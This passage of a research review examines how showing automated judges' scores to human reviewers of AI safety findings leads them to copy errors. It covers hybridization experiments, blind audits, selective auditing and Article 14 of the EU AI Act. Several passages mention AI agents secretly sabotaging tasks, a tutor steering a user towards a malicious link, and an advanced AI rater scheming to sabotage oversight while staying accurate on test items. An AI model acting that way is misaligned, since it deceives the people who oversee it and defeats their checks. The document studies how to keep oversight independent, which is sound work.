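| Read all ten with scores shown and copy half of them | 4 |
| Do the same, but open only five of the ten | 2 |
| Do the same, but submit only half of the edits they think are needed | 1 |

The losses multiply, so removing one leaves the others in place. If reviewers open five of ten findings and submit every edit they think is needed, hiding the scores raises the number they correct from two to four. Having them read all ten with the scores visible also raises it to four, and making both changes raises it to eight.

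The 80% may be optimistic. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, the harmful responses the judge missed involved subtle harm. Reviewers might also overlook subtle harm on their own, and they may be less willing to overrule a low score when they do notice it.

### How close the evidence comes to red-team reviewers

*DialogGuard* (Luo and Laban, 2026), one of the closest studies of safety reviewers, tests a tool that rates chatbot responses for problems such as manipulation and psychological harm. Twelve practitioners, including clinical psychologists and wellbeing advisers, used the tool, which showed them colour-coded risk scores with written reasons. They reported that its ratings mostly matched what they would flag themselves and caught borderline problems they might have missed.

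We would expect those comments if the tool was accurate, but also if its scores had changed what the practitioners thought. Luo and Laban did not have practitioners rate the same responses with the scores hidden, so the study can't separate the two explanations. The practitioners also reworded prompts until the tool showed a lower risk. In the main test of its accuracy, the tool's best method classified only 80% of responses correctly for manipulation, so a lower score did not guarantee a safer prompt.

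The next table grades each claim by how closely the people, material and task in the nearest study resemble red-team triage.

| Claim about red-team triage | Nearest evidence | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| Some judges pass harmful outputs as safe | Blind labels in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | Direct: measured on AI outputs |
| Judges can share an error on escalating chains | Three episodes in Owiredu-Ashley's study | Direct, but a tiny sample with a disputable reference |
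| Reviewers can reject wrong flags | Snapchat moderators who judged short posts | Close: professional safety reviewers, but an easier task |
| Reviewers leave some wrong scores unedited to avoid work | Crowd workers who checked emissions figures | Moderate: similar workflow, different people and material |
| A severity score pulls a reviewer's own rating towards it | Teachers who marked work after seeing a provisional mark or an AI-detection score | Moderate: similar rating task, different material |
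| Reviewers search less carefully when a judge finds no problem | Breast-screening readers who missed more cancers when the AI did | Distant: experts searching images |
| Severe findings with low scores go unread | Arithmetic from the dashboard's design | No experiment, but it follows if reviewers start with the highest scores and run out of time |

The Snapchat result covers only false flags, so it offers no reassurance about severe findings with low scores.

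## Scalable oversight and independent human judgment

*Scalable oversight* means supervising AI systems on work that people cannot reliably check unaided, such as thousands of lines of an agent's actions. Most methods give the reviewer help from another AI system, which might criticise an answer, argue both sides of a question or split the question into smaller ones. This help can reveal problems that a person would have missed, but it also shows reviewers the judgments of an automated system whose mistakes they are supposed to catch.

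### How copying weakens a second check

Suppose an automated judge misses 10% of harmful outputs, a blind human reviewer misses 20%, and a team acts on an output if either of them flags it. If their errors are independent, both miss 10% × 20% = 2% of the harms. Now suppose the reviewer sees the judge's verdict and copies it half the time. When the judge has missed a harm, the chance that the reviewer misses it too is:

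0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

Together they now miss 10% × 60% = 6% of the harms, three times as many as before.

However, the reviewer's overall miss rate falls from 20% to 15%, because they are copying a judge that is more accurate than they are. A second check is most useful on the harms the judge missed, and the share of these that the reviewer catches has fallen from 80% to 40%. A manager who tracked only the overall miss rate would not see this drop and would conclude that showing the verdict had helped.

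Hiding an AI's verdict from reviewers prevents them from copying it, but they still make some of the same errors as the AI because some items are hard for both. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ et al., 2026) compared people and AI models on 3,957 items, including chatbot messages that might be deceptive, household robot plans that might be unsafe, and factual questions. Committees of three unassisted crowd workers were wrong on 37.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 34.7%. Both were wrong on 22% of items, compared with the roughly 13% expected if their errors had been independent.

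### Why a majority vote can keep a shared error

As with pre-filled labels, a majority vote gives little protection against a wrong verdict that every reviewer has seen. Adding reviewers can make the result worse. The next table extends the example above to more reviewers, assuming that blind reviewers' errors are independent of each other.

| Number of reviewers | Harms missed by the judge and a majority of blind reviewers | Harms missed by the judge and a majority of reviewers who copy half the time |
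|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 6.8% |
| 25 | under 0.01% | 8.5% |

When the judge misses a harm, each reviewer who copies it half the time has a 60% chance of missing the harm too. Since that is more than half, adding reviewers makes the majority more likely to miss it. With enough reviewers, the majority would miss nearly everything the judge missed.

In this example, adding reviewers stops helping once the copying rate passes 0.375, where c + (1 − c) × 0.2 = 0.5. Several of the earlier estimates were close to 0.4, though none came from safety reviewers.

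*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) describes a voting-theory model with the same structure. Each voter follows an "opinion leader" with a fixed probability and otherwise uses their own judgment. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. That guarantee can fail if voters follow the leader too often.

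Karge shows that when the leader and the voters are equally accurate, the correlation between any two votes is the square of the copying rate, so a copying rate of 0.5 gives a correlation of 0.25. A formula in *Odds Law* (2026) implies that the vote share in such a group is no more stable than with 4 independent voters (1 / 0.25), however many people vote.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that unanimous approval can indicate a shared mistake when members' errors are more strongly correlated on bad items than on good ones. This suggests that a safety team should not count five matching "safe" labels as five separate confirmations if all five reviewers saw the same "safe" verdict.

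### Hybridization at Google DeepMind

*Hybridization* uses the AI's rating for some items and a human's rating for others, usually depending on how confident the AI is. The Wikipedia experiment included a version of this. People can rate their share of the items without seeing the AI's ratings, while the AI saves them time on the rest.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested hybridization at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters judged whether each sentence was factually accurate, and the researchers treated the majority verdict of three specially trained raters as the right answer.

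The AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They measured confidence in this verdict as the share of the remaining runs that agreed with it.

The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, while crowd workers without assistance were right on 75.1% individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Using the human majority on those 280 and the AI on the other 1,638 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

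The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new material. Hybridization also limited how much the human raters could improve accuracy, because about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were on sentences it was confident about, which the raters had no chance to correct. Even perfect human ratings on the other 280 sentences would have raised overall accuracy to only about 93.5%.

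### What helped people with the uncertain sentences

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the AI could help people rate the 280 sentences, even though it rated them less accurately than people did. They divided crowd workers into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unassisted, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The unassisted raters were right 71.3% of the time on sentences the AI judged correctly and 61.5% of the time on sentences it misjudged.

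| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | Rose to 79.3% | No clear change (64.0%) |
| Evidence and reasoning, but no verdict | Rose | No significant fall |
| Verdict alone | Rose | No significant fall |
| Verdict and confidence | Rose | Fell |
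| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Rose to 86% | Fell to about 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Rose to 84% | Fell |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is an estimate based on that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. Seeing the evidence, reasoning and verdict prevented about half of the mistakes people would have made when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, it led them to miss about a quarter of the answers they would have gotten right. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was not significantly better than the unassisted group's 67.3%.

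Search results with selected quotes were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. A likely reason is that the AI can find the right quote but draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a rater who sees only the quote can still reach the right answer. This result is one of the main arguments for showing evidence before a verdict. It needs some caution, though, because the researchers compared nine displays with the unassisted group. If none of the displays had any effect, the chance of at least one result this strong would still be up to about one in five.

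When the AI was wrong, showing its verdict alone did not cause a statistically significant loss, but showing the verdict with a confidence level did. However, the largest estimated effect among the displays without a significant loss was almost the same size as the effect of a verdict with confidence (−0.343 versus −0.356 on the statistical model's scale). The experiment therefore can't establish that a verdict is harmless on its own and becomes harmful only when a confidence level is added.

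The opposing arguments may have had little effect because people ignored them. They were twice as long as the next longest display, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides. Sekwenz and colleagues had more success with arguments about which legal provision a post broke.

Bonuses for accuracy didn't prevent over-reliance either. Some raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. When the AI was wrong, they still did significantly worse with its reasoning and verdict than without them. Higher pay had reduced over-reliance in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, but a wrong turn in a maze may be easier to spot than a flaw in a factual argument.

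### What changed when raters gained practice

Jain and colleagues reran the condition with search results and quotes to collect enough ratings for a majority vote. This time, the majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised hybrid accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the human raters had no assistance.

Practice probably explains part of the two-point gain, because people who had taken part before could join the new run. In a later round with more experienced raters, search results and quotes made almost no difference to hybrid accuracy, which was 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with them.

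The full display, with evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, now made raters worse. Their individual accuracy on the 280 sentences fell from 74.1% without assistance to 70.0% with it. Better raters have more to lose by following an AI that is right only 60.5% of the time. If they had copied its verdict on a random share of the sentences, a copying rate of about 0.30 would explain the fall:

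0.30 × 60.5% + 0.70 × 74.1% = 70.0%

An interface that helps new reviewers could therefore hinder them a few months later. This suggests that a safety team should repeat its comparison of assisted and blind reviewers as they gain experience.

### Smaller gains on a wider range of tasks

Hybridization worked for Jain and colleagues because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 1,886 items from nine sources. The items included expert-level exam questions, puzzles, questions about long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and 420 crowd workers answered without assistance.

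The researchers left one set of factual questions out of the hybridization test because GPT-5-mini was right on 98.3% of them. On the 952 test items from the other sources, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, the human majority 49.9%, and the best hybrid 69.3%. The hybrid's gain of 0.4 percentage points over GPT-5-mini is about four items and could easily be due to chance.

The hybrid could have gained more, because only the human majority was right on 8.9% of items. It missed nearly all of these opportunities because the AI's confidence didn't reveal them. On the deception transcripts, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. One set of transcripts showed agents that might be secretly sabotaging their assigned task, and GPT-5-mini misjudged about 40% of these transcripts with high confidence.

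For items on which the AI had low confidence, Xu and colleagues also showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 points when the AI's main answer was right but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. They adopted a suggestion 61% of the time even when the AI was wrong.

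Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, but it doesn't meet the stricter definition used here because people did no worse with the suggestions than without them. The second suggestion was sometimes right when the first was wrong, which may have offset some of the harm. In some of the cases the researchers read closely, people seemed to anchor on the first suggestion and overlook a correct second one.

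Another method split each question into subtasks and asked people to answer those on which the AI had low confidence. It failed on all 17 deception transcripts in the test. In one, an AI tutor tried to get someone to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The software produced ten subtasks about things like weeds and groundcover, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Such help can cause an omission error without showing a verdict on the suspicious behaviour, because it directs people away from the question they need to answer.

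### When assistance removes useful disagreement

In a follow-up study involving some of the same researchers, Shi and colleagues showed raters up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason. To reduce anchoring, they put the answers in random order and hid the model's confidence. The committees' overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without assistance to 61.7% with it. But on items that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

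On 12.7% of all items, people working alone were right and Sonnet was wrong. With assistance, that share fell to about 7%, so nearly half of the potential corrections were lost while overall accuracy stayed almost the same. The joint-miss example has the same pattern, since the reviewer's average record did not show the loss of an independent check.

The candidate lists often contained the right answer, but raters rarely chose it when Sonnet favoured another. On a dataset about deceptive messages, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer in only 11% of these cases. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet favoured, so the explanations may have swayed them.

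Assistance also made people more likely to approve dangerous robot plans. Without help, committees correctly judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans. They judged 81.2% correctly with candidate answers and 84.9% with a version of the subtask method that used Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Their accuracy on safe plans improved, so a team that looked only at average accuracy could overlook the unsafe plans they approved.

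These results are closer to safety review than most of the evidence on displayed scores, but the raters were crowd workers. Shi and colleagues collected the assisted and unassisted ratings in separate studies and could not establish that they had assigned people at random. The assistants also had no web search, while the models working alone could search on two of the datasets. The differences therefore don't prove that assistance had an effect.

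Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and other settings for hybridization. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, the hybrids averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human committee and the AI. Three routing methods all missed the same useful human corrections about 59% of the time in the datasets on deception and unsafe actions, but only 3% to 4% of the time in the other five. Routing failed most often on the tasks closest to safety review, partly because the AI could give the same wrong answer every time and appear certain.

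### Does independence matter when the judge is better than people?

Independent human judgment might seem to lose its value once automated judges are much more accurate than people. Reviewers would then be more accurate if they copied the judge, and when they disagreed with it, they would usually be wrong.

Results on the factual questions that Xu and colleagues left out support this view. GPT-5-mini was right on 98.3% of them and the human majority on 81.7%, so people could have corrected the model on at most 1.7% of items. That limit shrinks as judges make fewer mistakes.

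The other tasks show that a less accurate person can still be a useful check. On the test items, the human majority was 19 points less accurate than GPT-5-mini, but people alone were right on 8.9% of items, which made up more than a quarter of the AI's mistakes. A second AI can be a worse check than people even if it is more accurate. In Shi and colleagues' study, Gemini was more accurate overall than unassisted committees, but the committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and a model.

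Only the AI was right on about 28% of items, compared with 8.9% for the human, so a team that always took the human answer when the two disagreed would lose about three correct answers for each one it gained. Disagreement is still useful as a signal that someone should look more closely, when the reviewer has judged the item without seeing the AI's answer. Reviewers who copy the AI remove that signal on the items where the AI was wrong, along with many false alarms.

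These figures also can't show whether human checks are becoming more or less valuable. Shi and colleagues found a larger share of items on which only people were right (12.7%), but they had excluded datasets that AI models already handled well. AI models were about 96% accurate on two of the excluded datasets, which covered hidden backdoors in code and AI systems that exploit flaws in their tests. Models stronger than GPT-5-mini and Sonnet 4.6 would probably leave fewer mistakes for people to correct.

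Average accuracy matters less if an AI judge might deliberately mislead people. Jain and colleagues argue that advanced AI raters could learn to scheme and sabotage the rating process. Such a judge could be right on almost every test item and wrong on the few that mattered most to its plans. An independent reviewer would then be valuable even if their average accuracy were much lower. None of these experiments tested a judge that was trying to deceive its reviewers.

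A small number of cases suggest that people and AI may also notice different kinds of deception. In one of Xu and colleagues' datasets, people caught assistants that steered a conversation towards getting a researcher's email address, while the AI caught suspicious links that people had missed.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

A team may have good reason to rely on an automated judge for questions of fact, such as whether a chemical recipe would work, if the judge answers them more accurately than people do. Other questions, such as whether a joke about a recent tragedy is acceptable, depend partly on what people value, and the team may be asking reviewers in order to find out what people think. In that case, showing reviewers a verdict can change the opinions the team is trying to measure.

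Suppose 60% of people would call the joke unacceptable, but they first see an automated verdict of "acceptable" and copy it 40% of the time. Only 0.6 × 60% = 36% would then record "unacceptable", and the majority would appear to approve of the joke. Someone who tests the recipe might find a factual error in it, but no similar test would show that the joke's apparent approval came from the displayed verdict.

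Jain and colleagues argue that people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI about human preferences, and that AI systems can't work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them. This is a strong reason to keep collecting blind human judgments on questions of value, however accurate automated judges become on questions of fact. But it doesn't follow that one person's preferences represent everyone else's, or that a reviewer can predict another person's preferences better than an AI can.

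One of Shi and colleagues' datasets tested that kind of guess. Raters and models compared two chatbot replies, and the right answer was the reply the original user had preferred. On the test items, Sonnet matched the user's choice 53.4% of the time and unassisted committees 46.1%. Both results were close to chance, perhaps because neither the raters nor the models saw the earlier conversation.

In one case, someone asked about the negative effects of music on hormones and preferred a reply that ended with a question about a film they had watched. All three unassisted raters agreed with that preference. Sonnet's assistance called the film question out of place and favoured the other reply, as did all three raters who saw the assistance. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it can't show how often such reversals happen. The film question probably made sense to the person,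 but neither the AI nor the raters had the context to know that.

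## Interface designs that preserve independent judgment

A reviewer who records a judgment before seeing the score can't have copied the score. Asking for that judgment first is one of several *cognitive forcing functions*, steps that interrupt quick, habitual decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a deliberate pause before a diagnosis.

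### Deciding before the score appears

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of presenting AI suggestions with 199 online workers. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In one version, they decided before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it.

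| What participants saw | Right ingredient, all meals | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | about 40% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% | about 72% |
| Suggestion after one of the three steps | 57% | 27% | about 67% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The steps roughly halved the damage from wrong suggestions, but participants still did much worse on the meals with wrong suggestions than people working alone. Overall accuracy barely changed, apparently because the steps also made people use the right suggestions a little less. The differences between the three steps were within the margin of error, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than a simple delay.

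Participants found the versions with an added step more complex. People who liked or trusted a version more also tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. A team that chooses its review tool by user satisfaction could therefore easily choose the one that misleads reviewers most.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with experts. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's confidence from the start, with a red triangle beside any finding it rated at 60% or more. The other eight recorded a diagnosis before seeing any of this.

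Radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI on 89% of findings, compared with 91% for the others. The difference looks small because most findings were absent and easy to agree on. When the AI flagged a finding, those who decided first reported it 65% of the time, compared with 71% for the others. Almost all of this gap came from findings that did not need urgent care, perhaps because radiologists looked harder for the urgent ones whatever the AI showed.

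On the findings with the clearest right answers, radiologists who decided first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) and slightly less accurate when it was right (94% compared with 96%). With so few radiologists, these differences could be due to chance. Deciding first didn't take longer (the median was 139 seconds per X-ray, compared with 152), but speeds varied so much between people that the experiment could have missed a modest slowdown.

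The bigger drawback was that radiologists who decided first hardly used the AI. They changed only 70 of 10,560 decisions, about 5% of those where they disagreed with it, even though the AI was more accurate than they were (94% compared with 90%). When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Their own first judgments seem to have anchored them.

A safety team that adopts this design will get independent first labels, but it shouldn't expect reviewers to correct themselves afterwards. It could send disagreements to a second reviewer who has seen neither verdict. This advice is an inference from the radiologists' behaviour, and nobody appears to have tested it on safety reviewers.

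Nor does deciding first guarantee a thorough search, as Alberdi and colleagues warned.

### When the AI sees the human's answer

Reviewers can also lose independence by discussing a verdict with the language model that produced it. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 American doctors worked through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start. The other group answered first with ordinary references such as PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and decided whether to revise.

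Doctors who used the AI first scored 85%. Those who used it second scored 75% before consulting it and 82% after. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so on average neither group did better than the AI alone.

These doctors revised their answers much more readily than the veterinary radiologists did. In the second-opinion group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The AI wrote a synthesis that described where it disagreed with the doctor and criticised both positions. This may have given doctors more reason to reconsider than a percentage and a red triangle would.

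But the AI's second opinion wasn't independent, even though its instructions were to finish its own analysis before considering the doctor's answers. Everett and colleagues took a random sample of 29 cases from each group and compared the AI's diagnoses with the three that a doctor had first proposed for the same case. The AI's list included all three diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received the doctor's answers along with the case, and 3% of the time when it had received only the case. For the recommended next steps, the overlap was complete 52% and 24% of the time, respectively.

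Everett and colleagues decided to make this comparison only after noticing the pattern in transcripts, and 58 cases is a small sample. Even so, the difference between 14 complete matches out of 29 and 1 out of 29 is hard to explain by chance. A doctor who saw the AI list all three of their diagnoses could reasonably have felt more confident, although part of that agreement came from the AI copying the doctor.

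Human reviewers and automated judges therefore both need protection from each other's answers. Telling the model to ignore the human's answer did not make its judgment independent here, so a safety team should have the automated judge score each item in a separate session that contains no reviewer notes, and store that score before anyone compares it with the reviewer's. If a red-teamer pastes in a finding with the comment "probably harmless" and asks for a severity score, a low score is only weak evidence that the finding is harmless, because the comment may have influenced it. A model newer than GPT-4 might resist such comments better, but with a separate session the team doesn't have to rely on that.

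### Evidence without a verdict and labels without a default

A tool can also show reviewers the judge's evidence while hiding its verdict. The best support for this design comes from the Google DeepMind experiment, where search results and quotes helped new raters without making them significantly worse when the AI was wrong. Evidence takes longer to read than a bare verdict, and the design's weak point is that the judge selects the evidence. If the judge misses the dangerous line in a transcript, it won't quote that line, and the reviewer may not look for it.

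Evidence also doesn't help much if reviewers can reveal the verdict with one click. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) gave 92 radiologists 15 mammograms with a suggested BI-RADS category for each breast. The suggestion was hidden behind a button, as in one of Buçinca and colleagues' designs, but radiologists clicked it in 84% of tasks. Some also had a heatmap of suspicious areas, which they most often opened before the suggestion. Radiologists with a heatmap made about as many errors as those without one.

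Making reviewers choose a label from the full list, as Kaleidoscope does, adds a few seconds per item but makes the record more meaningful, because an unread item can't pass with a default label. It doesn't make the label independent, though, since Schroeder and colleagues' annotators adopted most suggestions even when they had to choose their own labels.

### Planted errors, warnings and training

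Over-reliance is hard to see in ordinary work because nobody knows which scores are wrong. A team can detect it by inserting items whose right answers it already knows and attaching wrong scores to some of them. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues did this with 8 of the 30 suggestions in their study of radiologists. The radiologists chose the right category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong.

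Applying the method used earlier for the mammography experiment to these figures gives a copying rate of 0.50 and an unaided accuracy of about 56%. In cases where radiologists never opened the suggestion, they were right 61% of the time. That is reasonably close, although they chose when to skip the suggestion and often did so on clearly normal or clearly abnormal cases.

The planted errors have to resemble the judge's real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants caught typos far more often than misapplied definitions, so a team that planted only typos would overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. A red team should plant both severe findings with low scores and harmless findings with high scores, since reviewers may respond differently to each. It must also keep planted items from reaching the final dataset or triggering a real decision. If it plants too many, reviewers may learn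 to distrust a judge that is usually right.

Planted errors are better for measuring reviewers' performance than for improving it, because early wrong suggestions did not make participants in Beck and colleagues' study noticeably more careful.

Warnings are the easiest remedy to add, but they have the weakest support. Before the task, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed some radiologists a video about the pitfalls of medical AI, its benefits, or both. None of the videos significantly affected their errors. With only 92 radiologists across seven groups, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result fits Skitka's finding that training reduced one kind of error but not the other. A small accuracy bonus also did not help Beck and colleagues' participants.

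A warning such as "The judge misses about 40% of attacks that unfold over several steps" would at least help a reviewer decide which transcripts to read closely, which a general warning does not. This is an inference, since none of these experiments tested such specific warnings.

### When showing the score is the better policy

If an automated judge is good, hiding its scores means reviewers will make mistakes that the scores would have prevented, as the Wikipedia and aneurysm experiments showed.

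The copying model gives a simple rule for average accuracy. If reviewers are right a share a of the time, the judge is right a share p of the time, and reviewers copy at rate c, their accuracy with the score on screen is:

c × p + (1 − c) × a

This is higher than a whenever p is higher than a. So if the judge is more accurate than the reviewers on the items they see, showing its score raises their average accuracy, however much they copy it.

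The last condition matters when the AI handles the confident cases and people get the rest. Based on a formal analysis, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky recommend showing people the AI's prediction on those uncertain cases, although the benefit they measured in their experiment was too small to distinguish from zero. At Google DeepMind, the AI was less accurate than people on the uncertain sentences, and showing its reasoning and verdict made practised raters worse. A team needs to know which situation it is in, and can find out only by having people judge some uncertain items without seeing the AI's output.

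Buçinca and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison between showing a suggestion immediately and making people pause first. Pausing raised accuracy by about 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. If w is the share of items on which the AI is wrong, the two policies are equally accurate on average when 19w = 5(1 − w), so w is about 21%. Below that error rate, showing the suggestion immediately is more accurate on average. But if a mistake does four times as much harm when the AI is wrong as when it is right, the break-even rate falls to about 6%. These thresholds come from a task in which people chose ingredients, so only the method carries over to safety review.

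Average accuracy isn't always what a team wants from its reviewers.

| What the team needs | When to show the score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The best decision on each item, from a judge that is better than its reviewers | From the start | Copying a better judge raises accuracy |
| A check on a judge that may miss rare, severe harms | After a recorded first judgment | The first judgment can still expose the judge's mistakes |
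| Labels to validate or train a judge | Never, or only after the label is final | Copying inflates agreement and passes on errors |
| Reviewers' opinions on questions of value | Never, or only after the opinion is final | The score changes the opinion the team is trying to measure |

Most organisations need more than one of these things from the same queue. They can show the score on most items and hide it on the rest.

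### A random blind audit

Hiding scores on a random share of items gives a team a continuous supply of blind labels from its own reviewers and material. If hiding the score lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, as in the Wikipedia experiment, hiding it on a tenth of the items would lower overall accuracy by only about 0.35 points. Letting reviewers revise their labels after they see the score could recover some of that loss.

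Software randomly decides whether to include each item in the audit. For audited items, it hides every trace of the judge's output, including colours, highlights and the item's place in a ranked queue. The reviewer records a first judgment, which the software locks before showing the score. The reviewer then gives a final judgment. For all other items, the score is visible from the start.

The log needs these entries:

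- **First judgment:** the reviewer's blind label, with the time taken. This stays empty for items outside the audit.
- **Score shown:** the exact number, colour or label, when it appeared, and which version of the judge produced it.
- **Final judgment:** the label the organisation acts on, with the reviewer's identity and the time taken.

The team can then compare how often reviewers agree with the score when they see it from the start and how often their first judgments agree with it when it is hidden. Rearranging the earlier formula for observed agreement gives the copying rate:

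c = (agreement with score shown − agreement with score hidden) / (1 − agreement with score hidden)

If reviewers agree with the judge on 88% of ordinary items and 80% of audit items, c is 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.40.

A low rate of switching to the judge's verdict on audit items doesn't show that the ordinary interface is safe, because it doesn't measure how often reviewers copy a verdict they see from the start. The veterinary radiologists who decided first switched in only about 5% of disagreements. Their first answers had matched the AI on about 88% of findings. With that 88% as the blind baseline, the formula gives a copying rate of roughly a quarter for the colleagues who saw the AI from the start.

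The next table shows how precise the estimate would be if the true agreement rates were 88% and 80% and the team audited one item in ten.

| Audit items | Ordinary items | Likely range for a copying rate of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 0.08 to 0.61 |
| 400 | 3,600 | 0.26 to 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.31 to 0.48 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals that treat every item as independent. In practice they would be wider, because judgments by the same reviewer tend to be correlated. An audit of 400 items is enough to show that copying is substantial, while an audit of 100 is barely enough to show that it exists.

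A team should also calculate the rate separately for items the judge labeled safe and items it labeled harmful, because a reviewer who copies a wrong "safe" label lets a harmful item through. This takes more data, since an audit of 400 items will contain only about eight severe ones if 2% of items are severe. The team can audit some kinds of item more often, such as long transcripts with low scores, as long as it records each item's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

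The estimate has two weaknesses. Reviewers can see that the score is missing and may take more care, or they may be less practised at working without it. Like every earlier estimate, this copying rate also includes cases in which the score rightly changed a reviewer's mind. To separate good influence from bad, the team needs careful reference labels, made without seeing the score, for a random sample of both audit and ordinary items.

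### Selective auditing

A random audit measures how well the reviewers and the judge perform but catches few individual mistakes, because it leaves out most items. *Selective auditing* aims to catch as many of an AI's errors as possible with minimal human work. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) develops methods for this and tests them on tasks that include screening harmful requests to language models.

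In their simplest method, a person audits every decision whose confidence falls below a threshold and spot-checks the others at random. The threshold moves whenever an audit finds an error. Let α be the share of errors the team is willing to leave unaudited, π the chance that the item had of being audited, and η a step size chosen in advance. The threshold changes by:

η × (1 − π − α) / π

Suppose the team accepts 10% of errors going unaudited, audits every decision below the confidence threshold, and spot-checks 5% of those above it. An error found by a spot check represents about 20 confident errors, 19 of them unaudited, so it raises the threshold by 17η. An error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.1η. These changes balance when about 10% of all errors go unaudited.

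Gibbs and colleagues proved that this works even if the AI's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, though the team would then have to audit more. The share of errors that escape an audit differs from the target by at most (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors, where γ is the spot-check rate. If η is 0.01 and γ is 0.05, the difference is at most 10 percentage points after 1,200 expected errors and 1 point after 12,000. The guarantee is therefore weak for rare, severe failures, and Gibbs and colleagues propose a different error measure for these.

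The guarantee also assumes that an auditor who reviews an AI's error always corrects it. Anchoring would break that assumption, because the auditor sees the AI's proposed decision before accepting or correcting it. Suppose 10% of the AI's errors go unaudited, and auditors who can't see the proposal miss 20% of the rest. Then 10% + 90% × 20% = 28% of errors get through. If auditors see the proposal and copy it half the time, they miss 50% + 50% × 20% = 60% of the errors they review, and the total rises to 10% + 90% × 60% = 64%.

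The method would still appear to meet its 10% target, because it counts only the errors that auditors recognise. A team could avoid this by having auditors judge each item before they see the proposal. The spot checks already select items with a known probability, so the auditors' first judgments could also serve as the random blind audit.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law names automation bias but doesn't require any of these designs. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on their output, and can disregard, override or reverse that output.

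Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The article doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first one's conclusion. Both could also make the same mistake if they start from the system's match.

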